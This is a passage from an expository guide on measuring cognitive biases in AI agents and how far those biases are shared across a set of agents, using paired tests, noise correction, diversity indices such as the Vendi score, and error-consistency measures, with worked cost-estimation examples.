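The same fifty runs are almost three times as informative when the department spreads them over 25 projects. Even an unlimited number of runs on one project would leave a standard error of 0.18. The department does not know the 0.18 in advance, but it can estimate the standard error by calculating one index per project and dividing the standard deviation of those indices by the square root of the number of projects. It still needs at least two runs per version on some projects to separate noise from real differences between projects.

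Kraishan's study ran each version ten times but had only five scenarios per bias, and it treated the scenario as the unit of evidence. Loss aversion had the largest average effect, −0.586, and ran against the human direction in all seven models. But the effect varied so much across the five scenarios that its 95% interval ran from −0.914 to +0.031, which includes zero. Anchoring had a much smaller effect, +0.163, but it was statistically reliable because it was consistent across scenarios.

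### Refusals, wording and model updates

An agent that refuses to answer can look unbiased. In Xiao and Yu's anchoring test, the model GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of trials. They counted these trials as not adopting the wrong answer, which leaves little room for any effect to appear. *CogBias* likewise found many refusals and almost no stereotyping on its social questions.

The department should count refusals separately for each version and work out how much they could change the result. If an agent picks the biased option in 30 of 100 treatment trials and refuses in 15, and picks it in 20 of 100 control trials without refusing, the effect is between 10 and 25 percentage points. Missing cost estimates can't be bounded this way because an estimate can be arbitrarily high. Jhang therefore uses only items with no missing answers, although a model may be more likely to complete the easy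 ones.

Small changes in wording can also change a result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) crossed nine models with different personas, anchor distances, ways of presenting the anchor, questions and rules for outliers. This produced 2,430 ways to run what is nominally one anchoring test, and a researcher who tries several can report the most striking result. To prevent this, the department should fix a few wordings in advance and report the results for all of them. The answer format can also affect results. In one of Jhang's experiments, asking for weights along with several candidate estimates raised the average error on base-rate questions by 2.75 percentage points.

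Settings also need checking, because they do not always have the intended effect. Kraishan asked four of the seven models to think for up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models process). GPT-5.1 used an average of about 117 tokens at each limit. Asking for more thinking did not reliably reduce the size of the biases in any of the four models.

A provider may also change a model without changing its name. Alternating the two versions of each scenario protects the comparison between them, because an update then affects both, but a profile measured last month may no longer be valid. The department should therefore record the date and model identifier of every run, and repeat a small fixed set of scenarios from time to time.

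### What tests of many models have found

The largest of these studies, by Knipper and colleagues, covers eight biases in 45 models. Psychologists helped to write 220 scenario templates, between 20 and 40 for each bias. A program filled in each template in 25 different ways and presented each result at five levels of detail, which made 27,500 prompts. Some models answered the prompts at several temperatures, and the 45 models together gave 2,887,500 responses. The models included GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and many open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. None of them dates from 2026.

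Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model. Rates also varied widely between biases within the same model. Gemma 2 27B almost never gave biased answers on confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), but did so 58.8% of the time on framing. Adding detail to the prompts reduced most biases but increased overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by character and overlook circumstances.

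The study is less precise than its millions of responses make it look. All 125 prompts from one template share its peculiarities, so a claim about framing in general is based on 30 templates. The score is the share of biased answers, with no matched control, so a model counts as biased even if it would have chosen the same option without the trigger. The score also counts irrelevant answers as resistance.

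*CogBias* does use pairs, but tests only GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Its triggers for errors of judgment, such as anchors and sunk costs, shifted answers by −4.3, −7.7 and −2.7 percentage points respectively. Each figure averages several biases, so opposite shifts may have cancelled out. When the models compared two texts, their choice depended on the texts' order in 30%, 56% and 66% of cases.

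*CogBias* also tried to correct the biases with instructions. The instructions greatly reduced the preference for the first option, but accuracy on the judgment questions fell by 4.4%. Adding a line such as "ignore irrelevant numbers" to an agent's instructions therefore creates a new agent, whose biases the department has to measure again.

### Where the biases come from

Developers first *pretrain* a model on a huge body of text and then *finetune* it on a smaller set, often of instructions and good responses. Itzhak and colleagues tested which stage determines a model's biases. They finetuned separate copies of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on the instruction dataset that each model's developers had used and on the dataset used for the other model. They repeated every combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases in each resulting model.

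Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias profiles than models finetuned on the same instruction data, which suggests that finetuning did not determine the biases. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 on a measure of how well the groups separate, where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had finetuned.

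Pretraining mattered more in this comparison, but 0.104 is a loose grouping, and individual biases varied noticeably between seeds. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the pretraining text alone may not explain the result. All four base models are small and old, and developers have since come to use much more post-training. The result still gives someone assembling a set of agents reason to suspect that those built on the same base model have similar biases, which they can check by comparing the agents' profiles.

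Text that an agent reads while working can also bias it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B the abstract of one of three papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They then asked whether the model would accept various gambles. Models that had read about strong loss aversion showed more of it, even though the papers describe it as a bias. But the prompt also told the models to use only the information provided, and that instruction may explain some of the effect. Whatever the cause, the department should test its agents with the guidance documents they will use.

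### Do short tests predict behaviour in longer tasks?

Most of the results so far come from single questions, whereas an agent in use may search files, open some of them and decide when to stop. Xiao and Yu studied this difference in ten models, several of them from 2026. They invented small worlds of 19 to 29 short documents and asked a factual question about each world. In the anchoring test, the first page of search results showed one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Only the order of the supporting documents changed between versions. For comparison, the models also answered without searching, with all the relevant documents in the prompt.

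The table gives the results for six of the models, in percentage points. The first two columns show how much more often a model adopted the wrong answer when its document came first. The third shows how much less often a model changed its approach after a record of dead-end work than after a neutral one. The last shows how much accuracy a model lost when the user suggested a wrong answer.

| Model | Order, while searching | Order, all documents supplied | Dead-end work | User's wrong guess |
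|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 21.5 |

A department using only the short version would have found no order effect in nine of the ten models, but during the search the effect was clear in nine. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses to tell. A large bias of one kind also does not predict a large bias of another. MiniMax had the largest order effect while searching but showed no effect from dead-end work.

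This is good evidence against relying on a clean result from a short test, but short tests may still have some predictive value. The two conditions differed in several ways. In the search task, models saw brief extracts first and had only three actions for searching and opening documents, while in the short test they received every relevant text in full. The short test may have been too easy to reveal a bias. Qwen3-Next, the only model with a detectable effect in the short test, also had a large effect while searching, but a single model is weak evidence. A fairer test would use harder short questions and compare scores on both kinds of task across many agents.

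In people, too, the size of some biases depends on what comes before the question. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) gave 1,648 people classic decision problems through a chatbot, and found that a demanding conversation beforehand strengthened some of the biases.

Longer tasks also show where an error arises. When the user suggested a wrong answer, GPT-5.6 Sol found less of the evidence against it, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 usually opened that evidence and still lost accuracy. These errors may need different remedies. When instructed to look for contrary evidence, MiniMax opened more of it, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

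The department can build its paired tests from the agent's real work. It would give an agent the same complete project file twice, changing only the order of two documents, and compare the final estimates. The agent should have the tools and limits it will have in actual use. These trials cost more than short questions, so the department can run fewer of them and should spread them over as many projects as possible.

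## Measuring the spread of biases across the set

After testing its agents, the works department can put the results in a table with a row for each agent and a column for each bias. Suppose it has tested four agents for two biases, and every score has a standard error of 0.05.

| Agent | Anchoring | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| F | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| G | 0.45 | 0.30 |
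| Mean | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The shared bias is 0.30 in both columns, but the remedies differ. If the agents really differ in anchoring as much as their scores do, the department can reduce that bias by relying more on agent D. For framing, no agent is a better choice than the others, so the department would have to find another kind of agent or change the documents that trigger the bias.

### Removing measurement noise

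Four identical agents would still get slightly different scores, so the raw differences within a column overstate the spread. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, derives the correction. Each measured score is a true value plus a measurement error, and if the two are unrelated, their variances add. Therefore

(spread of biases)² = observed variance between agents − average squared standard error

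The anchoring scores differ from their mean by −0.20, 0, 0.05 and 0.15. Their squares add up to 0.065, and dividing by 3 gives an observed variance of 0.0217. Subtracting 0.05² = 0.0025 leaves 0.0192, so the corrected standard deviation is about 0.14.

For framing, the observed variance is only 0.0003, and the subtraction gives −0.0022. A variance cannot be negative, so the convention is to report zero. Zhu and colleagues did this for some of their estimates of how much a model's scores vary between repeated answers to the same task. They explain that a zero estimate means the variation is negligible relative to the remaining noise, not that it is exactly zero. The department has found a strong shared framing bias with no detectable spread around it.

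(Dividing by 3 treats the four agents as a sample. The earlier tables of cost estimators divided by the number of agents, because they described complete teams whose biases were known. On that definition the corrected anchoring spread is 0.12, and this is the figure to use in the formula that relates shared bias to average squared bias.)

If the measurement errors are independent and roughly normal, a 95% interval for the spread among these four agents is 0.08–0.20 for anchoring and 0–0.03 for framing. The interval for the shared bias is 0.25–0.35 for both. If the department wants to know how much agents of this sort differ in general, the anchoring interval widens to 0.07–0.55, because four agents are weak evidence about the others it could have bought.

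The results for the three models in *CogBias* come close to both cases. The models' rates of choosing the first option have a mean of 78% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. Sampling error alone would produce about that much spread, even if each rate came from all 1,760 opinion questions in the source dataset. The share of their choices that depended on the order of two texts has a mean of 51% and a standard deviation of 19 points. Even if each share came from only 50 comparisons, removing the sampling error would still leave a standard deviation of 17 points.

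Agents differ in how noisy they are, so each needs its own standard error. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) had three small models score 2,000 translations and repeated the scoring to measure its noise. The standard deviation of a single score was 0.072 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.121 for Mistral 7B and 0.346 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama would need about 23 times as many runs as Qwen to reach the same standard error.

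### Agents, scenarios and runs

Four identical agents with independent errors of 0.05 would have framing scores this close together only about 4% of the time. One likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because all four agents took the same test. If the department picked projects that provoke an unusually strong bias in every agent, all four scores would be too high. This shared error is part of each agent's standard error but adds nothing to the differences between agents, so subtracting the full standard error removes too much.

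*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compares pairs of models question by question because similar models tend to do well or badly on the same questions. This makes the difference between their scores less noisy than either score.

To make the right correction, the department has to split the variation by source. Educational researchers have a standard method for this, *generalizability theory*, which they developed for tests in which marks depend on the pupil, the question and the examiner. Applied to anchoring, it describes each measured index as

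index = overall mean + agent + project + agent-by-project + run noise

and estimates a variance for every term after the mean. Suppose that each agent's score comes from 29 projects, with two runs per anchor on each. With the noise levels assumed in the earlier section on testing, this gives the standard error of 0.05. The table shows one possible breakdown.

| Source of variation | Variance | What it contributes to the variance between agents' averages |
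|---|---|---|
| Agent: some are more susceptible overall | 0.0199 | 0.0199 |
| Project: some provoke more bias in every agent | 0.0200 | 0, because all agents face the same projects |
| Agent-by-project: agents react to different projects | 0.0124 | 0.0124 / 29 = 0.0004 |
| Run-to-run noise | 0.0800 | 0.0800 / 58 = 0.0014 |

The last column adds up to the observed 0.0217. The correct amount to subtract is therefore 0.0018 rather than 0.0025, which raises the anchoring spread from 0.138 to 0.141. The difference would be larger if the projects had a larger effect and the runs were less noisy.

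Using the same projects for every agent does, however, make the estimate of the shared bias less precise. An unlucky choice of projects shifts all four scores together, and averaging over the agents doesn't remove the shift. The standard error of the mean is 0.034, compared with 0.025 if the errors were independent, so the interval for the shared bias widens to between 0.23 and 0.37.

The department can estimate the variances by working up the table from the bottom. Differences between repeated runs of one agent on one project give the run noise. The department then predicts each agent's result on each project from the agent's average and the project's average. The variance of the prediction errors, minus the part due to run noise, gives the agent-by-project variance. Finally, the department takes the variance of the agents' overall averages and subtracts what the two lower rows contribute,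 which leaves the variance between agents.

Repeated runs measure run noise only if each response is generated separately. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the service that passed requests to the models cached their responses, so 99.8% of the repeats at first came back as exact copies and the run noise appeared to be zero. Identifiers attached to the responses revealed the problem. The department should keep such identifiers and switch off caching before it concludes that an agent is consistent.

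### Noise audits

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend that organisations carry out *noise audits*, in which several professionals independently judge the same cases. An audit measures unwanted variation, which *Noisy Decisions* (2021), a software designer's summary of their book, calls "system noise". In the table, system noise covers every difference that depends on who handled the case and when. For the department's anchoring index, it is √(0.0199 + 0.0124 + 0.0800) = 0.34. System noise excludes project variance, since cases are supposed to differ.

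An audit can show disagreement only about the cases its designers wrote. A well-known study gave American judges the same brief descriptions of offences and defendants, stripped of distracting detail. Simple Justice's *the sound of uniqueness* (2021), a post on a law blog, objects that these descriptions left out the effect of lawyers' advocacy. The department must likewise choose between testing its agents on tidy summaries and testing them on the complete files they will read.

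Audits of language models have found very different mixtures of noise. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Gemini models, had three judge models from different laboratories score 1,200 responses three times each. It found that differences between the responses explained 67.2% of the variance in the scores. Of the remaining variance, 46% came from rerunning the same judge and roughly half from the choice of judge, including judges' different reactions to particular responses. Taking the best of three votes from one judge therefore addresses only about half of the noise.

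At the other extreme, *A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions* (Ng, Reese and Zeneli) found little or no variation when two models repeated their predictions of legal decisions, although the models were barely more accurate than chance. This was a small hackathon project, so other models may well behave differently.

An audit can also include other sources of variation. *Where Does the Noise Come From?* (Żatuchin, 2026) examines which brands models recommend, and separates the variation due to rerunning a question from the variation due to rewording it, changing the model or changing the language. For the department, rewording is probably the most important source to add, because two of its offices are unlikely to write the same prompt.

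The results also depend on which agents take part. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimates how reliably one AI judge could rank systems on the benchmark MT-Bench if it scored an unlimited number of items. This reliability is the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the variance from judges' differing reactions to particular systems. With nine judges, it was 0.600. Removing a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge served through a different provider raised it to 0.798. The department should name the agents behind any figure for spread, since one poor agent can make a set look diverse.

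### Comparing whole profiles

The next table gives the percentage of biased answers for each of four of the 45 models that Knipper and colleagues tested. Their published scores measure resistance to bias, so each percentage here is 100 minus the published score.

| Model | Anchoring | Framing | Overattribution | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 27.9 | 5.9 | 34.4 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.4 | 19.0 | 10.6 | 47.3 |
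| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.2 | 32.1 | 35.2 | 59.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.3 | 25.5 | 46.0 | 45.4 |
| Mean | 22.5 | 20.6 | 31.6 | 45.1 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 12.9 |

Representativeness bias here means judging people by how well they fit a stereotype. The standard deviations are not corrected for noise. The anchoring figures come from 40 scenario templates. If a model answered every variant of a template the same way, the standard error of its figure would be about 6.6 points, so the differences in anchoring could be noise.

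The simplest way to measure the distance between two profiles is to square the difference on each bias, add up the squares and take the square root. The distance between GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 36 points, nearly all of it from overattribution. The distance between o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash is 42 points, nearly all of it from framing and representativeness. Similar distances can therefore come from different biases. Measurement noise inflates distances. If the errors are independent, each squared difference is too large on average by the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors.

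A *covariance matrix* keeps more of this information. Its diagonal contains the variance of each bias across the agents, and its other entries show which biases rise and fall together. In these four models, framing and representativeness have a correlation of 0.95, so knowing one almost determines the other. (With only four models, such a high correlation could easily arise by chance.)

The *participation ratio* summarises the matrix as a count of the independent directions in which agents differ. It uses the matrix's eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which are the variances along its independent directions:

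participation ratio = (sum of the λ's)² / (sum of the λ²'s)

The participation ratio is 2 for two uncorrelated biases with equal variances, 1.6 if their correlation is 0.5, and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. It is 1.97 for the four models above, so they differ in about two ways even though the table has four columns. For the finetuned models of Itzhak and colleagues, the two largest directions account for 29.6% and 18.3% of the variation across 32 biases, so the participation ratio must lie between about 4.7 and 8.3, however the remaining variation is divided among the other directions.

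The participation ratio does not depend on how large the differences are. Agents that differ by a thousandth in three independent ways score 3, and so do agents that differ greatly in three independent ways. The ratio also cannot exceed the number of agents minus one, so a test of four agents can find at most three directions, however many biases it covers.

### Rao's index and the Vendi score

Ecologists use *Rao's quadratic entropy* to measure the diversity of species. For agents, it is the average distance between two agents drawn at random, where the same agent may come up twice:

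Q = sum over all pairs (i, j) of p(i) × p(j) × d(i, j)

Here p(i) is the weight of agent *i*, and d(i, j) is the chosen distance between agents *i* and *j*. With squared distance and equal weights, Q is twice the population variance, because it is the average squared difference between two independent draws from the set. That difference averages zero, so its average square equals its variance, which is the sum of the variances of the two draws. For example, the six squared differences between the anchoring scores of agents D to G add up to 0.26. Each pair can come up in two orders out of 16 possible draws, so Q = 2 × 0.26 / 16 = 0.0325, which is twice the population variance of 0.065 / 4 = 0.01625.

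A department that reports both numbers therefore reports the same information twice. Rao's index, Q, is more useful when agents handle different shares of the work. If one agent overprices by 10% and another underprices by 10%, their biases differ by 20 percentage points, so the squared distance is 400. If each agent handles half of the cases, Q is 200. If one handles 90% of them, Q falls to 72, because two randomly chosen cases usually went to the same agent.

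The *Vendi score* counts distinct profiles. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a similarity between every two members of a set, which is 1 for identical members and 0 for completely different ones. They put the similarities in a matrix, divide it by the number of members and compute the eigenvalues, which then add up to 1. The score is

Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ ln λ)

The Vendi score ranges from 1, when all members are identical, to the number of members, when all are completely different. For two agents with a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 1.75. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends this to a family of scores that give more or less weight to large eigenvalues. The order-2 score is 1 divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is the participation ratio's formula applied to similarities. It is 1.6 for the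 same two agents.

Friedman and Dieng criticize average distance mainly because it does not account for correlations between features. Suppose that each agent either has or lacks each of two biases, and that the similarity between two agents is the share of these biases on which they match. In set X, two agents have both biases and two have neither. In set Y, each of the four agents has a different combination of biases.

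| Measure | Set X | Set Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rao's index with squared distance | 1 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 1 | 2 |
| Vendi score | 2 | 2.83 |

Rao's index is the same for both sets because each bias is equally common in both. The other two measures are higher for set Y, where an agent with one bias is no more or less likely to have the other.

Adding an agent can lower the Vendi score. Two completely different agents score 2, but adding two more copies of one of them lowers the score to 1.75. The score also differs from the effective number of agents, which depends on how errors correlate across items. Four agents may have distinct profiles and still make most of their mistakes on the same projects.

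### How scaling, correlated tests and centring change the answer

All of these measures depend on choices people make before calculating them, most obviously the choice of units. Two uncorrelated biases with equal variances have a participation ratio of 2. If the department records one of them on a scale with ten times as many points, its variance becomes 100 times the other's, and the ratio drops to 1.02. *CogBias* warns against comparing the sizes of its biases across families because each family has its own metric.

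A common remedy is to divide each bias by its standard deviation, but this gives biases that vary little between agents as much weight as those that vary a lot. For Knipper and colleagues' four models, standardising lowers the participation ratio from 1.97 to 1.66. Anchoring then counts as much as overattribution, even though the differences in anchoring may be pure noise. If the department standardises at all, it should first drop biases with no detectable spread.

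The Vendi score has a similar problem. *seqme* (2025), a software library for comparing biological sequences, notes that a distance d is commonly turned into a similarity with the Gaussian formula exp(−d²/2σ²). Whoever computes the score has to choose σ, which sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. Agents D and G have profiles about 0.35 apart. With σ = 0.1, the pair has a Vendi score of 2.00, so they count as two different agents. With σ = 1, the score is 1.14, so they count as almost the same agent.

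When tests are correlated, a distance based on them counts the same difference several times. If the department tests anchoring with three similar sets of questions and framing with one, anchoring contributes three terms to every distance. Averaging the three anchoring results before computing distances solves the problem when the tests clearly measure the same thing. Mahalanobis distance corrects for correlations more generally, but it requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is impossible with four agents and more than three biases.

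Centring determines whether the shared bias counts as diversity. Subtracting each column's mean, as a covariance matrix does, leaves only the differences between agents. Without this step, the framing column's average square is about 0.09, and the agents' differences account for only 0.0002 of it, so an analysis of the raw scores would mostly describe the bias they share. Subtracting each *agent's* mean, as a correlation between two profiles does, removes differences in the agents' overall levels of bias. Profiles of (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.6, 0.7) have a correlation of 1, although the second agent is far more biased. The department should therefore subtract the mean of each bias across agents, but not the mean of each agent across biases.

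### Weighting biases by their effect on the decision

Expressing every bias by its effect on the decision makes the choice of units less arbitrary. Suppose 80% of the department's files contain an old budget figure, which is on average 25% below the actual cost. An agent with an anchoring index of 0.30 will then underestimate costs by about 0.30 × 0.80 × 25% = 6% on average. Suppose 5% of files contain wording that could trigger a framing effect, and that a framing score of 1 would shift the estimate by 10%. A framing score of 0.30 then changes the average estimate by 0.15%. Anchoring therefore has 40 times as large an effect on the average cost estimate as framing, although both scores are 0.30.

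In these units, the anchoring spread of 0.14 becomes 2.8 percentage points of cost, while the framing column hardly matters. The department can also add up the effects within each agent. If anchoring lowers one agent's estimates by 4% and optimistic wording raises them by 1%, the net effect is −3%. Another agent with effects of −1% and −2% has the same net effect. The two agents have different profiles, but averaging their estimates would still leave an error of −3%. For combined cost estimates, the spread of these net effects is therefore more informative than any distance between profiles.

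In a yes-or-no decision, a bias matters only if it moves a case across the threshold. A 6% underestimate changes approvals only for projects close to the spending limit. The department can measure this by removing the old budget figures from a sample of files and counting how many approvals change.

An agent's bias can depend as much on the form of a decision as on its subject. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which language models comparing two equally qualified candidates more often chose the résumé with a woman's name, but came closer to parity when they rated résumés one at a time. An employer that only rates individual résumés should therefore give the result from pairs little weight. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found a similar effect in AI judges. When the judges scored answers from 0 to 5, the variance from their differing reactions to particular systems was comparable to the variance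 between the systems, but it was about a hundred times smaller than the variance between systems when they only picked the better of two answers. However, picking between two answers introduced a new bias, which raised a system's win rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points when its answer came first. This advantage had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems, so subtracting 8.6 from every result would not have corrected it.

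### Reporting shared bias and spread together

None of the measures of spread shows whether the agents are right. Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality, and for biases the natural one is the shared bias. For each important bias, the department should always report both the spread and the shared bias, each with an interval.

The intervals given earlier for the simple spread come from a formula. Intervals for variance components, participation ratios and Vendi scores are easier to get with a bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on many random resamples of the data. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a procedure for auditing brand recommendations, uses 2,000 resamples for its variance components. The department should resample whole projects, and in each resample it should keep all its agents and redo the noise correction.

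Resampling the agents with replacement would make the set look less diverse, because some agents would appear more than once. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) avoids this in a study of 73 websites with an order-2 Vendi score of 12.0. Leaving out one site at a time gives an interval of 9.1 to 15.0, while repeatedly drawing 66 of the 73 sites without replacement gives 11.0 to 12.8. The intervals differ considerably even with 73 sites, and neither method would give a trustworthy interval for four agents.

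Leaving out one agent at a time is still informative in a small set. Without agent D, the shared anchoring bias rises from 0.30 to 0.37 and the corrected spread falls from 0.14 to 0.06, so more than half of the measured spread depends on one agent.

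## Measuring how often agents make the same mistakes

To find out whether two agents make mistakes on the same projects, the works department has to compare their errors item by item, using items whose answers it knows. Bias profiles do not show this because they are averages.

For numerical answers such as cost estimates, the department lists each agent's signed error on every project and calculates the correlation between two agents' lists. Random variation between runs lowers this correlation. On one of Fortuna and Bertalanič's four sets of questions, errors from single runs of two different models had a correlation of 0.59, while errors from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.91. Dividing 0.59 by 0.91 gives about 0.65, an estimate of the correlation between the two models without that variation. Across all four sets, the uncorrected correlation between different models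 ranged from 0.37 to 0.60, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others.

The correlation between two agents' errors leaves out any bias they share. If both agents underprice by 20% and their errors are otherwise unrelated, the correlation is zero.

### Two agents and a hundred items

In many tasks, an answer is either right or wrong, with no numerical error to measure. Suppose the department asks agents H and J which of four causes raised the cost of each of 100 finished projects the most. An audit has already established the correct answers, and each agent is wrong on 30 projects.

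| | J right | J wrong |
|---|---|---|
| H right | 60 | 10 |
| H wrong | 10 | 20 |

The two agents choose the same wrong cause on 15 of the 20 projects that both get wrong. In the next table, *a* = 60 is the number of projects both get right, *b* = 10 and *c* = 10 are the numbers that each agent alone gets wrong, and *d* = 20 is the number both get wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | What it leaves out |
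|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate (in correctness) | (b + c) / 100 | 0.20 | Whether the agents are right or wrong when they match |
| Double-fault rate | d / 100 | 0.20 | How many joint errors their accuracy would lead one to expect |
| Yule's Q | (ad − bc) / (ad + bc) | 0.85 | How different the two error rates are |
| Phi | (ad − bc) / √[(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)] | 0.52 | Which wrong answers they choose |
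| Error consistency | (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) | 0.52 | Which wrong answers they choose |
| Agreement when both wrong | 15 / 20 | 0.75 | How often both are wrong |
| CAPA, with single answers | (0.75 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) | 0.48 | Whether a match is on a right or a wrong answer |

The disagreement rate and the double-fault rate are simple to calculate but easy to misread. If two agents are each wrong on ten of 100 projects, with no errors in common, their disagreement rate is 0.20 even though they never fail together. Two independent agents that are each wrong 45% of the time have a double-fault rate of about 0.20 because they make so many errors.

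Yule's Q compares the odds that J is wrong when H is wrong, which are 20 to 10, with the odds that J is wrong when H is right, which are 10 to 60. The first odds are 12 times the second, and Q converts this ratio to a scale from −1 to 1 as (12 − 1)/(12 + 1). Phi is the ordinary correlation between two lists in which 1 marks an error and 0 a right answer. The earlier formulas for averages need a correlation between errors, so phi is the measure to use in them.

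Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to compare image classifiers with people. H and J match in correctness on 80% of projects, while independent agents with the same accuracy would match on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Error consistency divides the agreement beyond chance, 80 − 58 = 22 percentage points, by the maximum possible, 100 − 58 = 42, which gives about 0.52. This is Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, applied to whether each answer is correct. It equals phi here only because H and J are equally accurate. Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers shared more of their errors with each other than people did. On two of three kinds of image, the overlap between classifiers' and people's errors was close to chance.

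None of the first five measures depends on which wrong answer the agents choose. This matters when agents vote among several options, because identical wrong answers can win a vote that scattered ones would split. Agreement when both are wrong does take this into account. When H and J are both wrong, they choose the same answer three quarters of the time, compared with a third if they chose among the three wrong options at random. But two agents that are both wrong on only one of 100 projects would score a perfect 1 if they chose the same wrong answer on that project.

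### Chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency so that different wrong answers count as disagreement. They call the result chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

An agent may give a probability for each option instead of a single answer. Observed agreement on an item is then the sum, over the options, of one agent's probability times the other's, and CAPA uses the average of this over all items. For expected agreement, let p₁ and p₂ be the average probabilities that the two agents give to the correct option:

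expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

When only single answers are available, each chosen option gets a probability of 1. H and J give the same answer on 60 + 15 = 75 projects. Their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52, so their CAPA is 0.48. With only two options, agents that are both wrong must have chosen the same answer, so CAPA with single answers reduces to error consistency.

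Using probabilities prevents small differences from looking like complete disagreement. If one agent gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ even though their judgments are nearly the same. Their observed agreement on the item is 0.50 with probabilities, but it would be 0 with only their top answers.

With this version of the measure, even identical agents can have a CAPA of zero. For example, two copies of an agent might give 70% to the right option and 10% to each of three wrong ones on every item. Their observed agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, which is also the expected agreement, so their CAPA is zero. This makes sense if the probabilities describe how the agent's answers vary between runs, because all the copies' errors would then come from noise, with no tendency to fail on the same items.

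CAPA combines agreement on right answers with agreement on wrong ones. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) consider this a weakness for anyone worried about joint failure. If H and J were both wrong on 25 projects and chose the same wrong cause on 10 of them, they would share five fewer identical mistakes, but they would still give the same answer on 75 projects and CAPA would still be 0.48.

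Tieman and Markou instead count identical wrong answers as a share of the cases in which at least one agent is wrong. For H and J this is 15/40, or 0.38. They also run every model five times on each item and compare every run of one model with every run of the other. If H picks a particular wrong cause in three of its five runs and J picks it in four, 12 of the 25 pairs of runs share that mistake. Comparing all the runs keeps information that would be lost by using a single run or each agent's most common answer.

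### How accuracy limits the measures

Suppose we replace H with a better agent, K, which is wrong on only five projects, all among the 30 that J gets wrong. Their errors then overlap as much as possible, and Yule's Q is 1. But phi is 0.35 and error consistency only 0.22, the highest values these two measures can take when the agents' error rates are 5% and 30%.

Low error consistency can mean that two agents make different mistakes or just that one makes far fewer. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) advise reading it together with both agents' accuracies, and comparing agents of similar accuracy where possible. Error consistency is zero if only one agent is always right, and undefined if both are.

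The score also has a lower limit. Two agents that are each wrong on 30 of 100 projects cannot score below −0.43, even if they have no errors in common. Only agents that are right exactly half the time can reach both −1 and 1.

Klein and colleagues show that, for two equally accurate agents, error consistency is the share of items on which one agent would have to copy the other, while answering independently on the rest, to produce the observed overlap. For H and J, the share is 52%. Of the 30 projects that H gets wrong, J would copy H's error on about 15.7 and independently get about 4.3 of the remaining 14.3 wrong, which gives the 20 joint errors. This doesn't mean that either agent actually copied the other. The interpretation also doesn't extend to larger groups, where the same pairwise correlations can arise from very different patterns of error.

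### How many items the department needs

An estimate of error consistency from only 100 projects is uncertain. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping over whole projects and using the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

For H and J, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.34 to 0.71. With 1,000 projects and the same proportions, the interval would be 0.47 to 0.58. In simulations with a true error consistency of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. They recommend using at least 1,000 items, with agents whose accuracy is about 75% and no higher than 90%.

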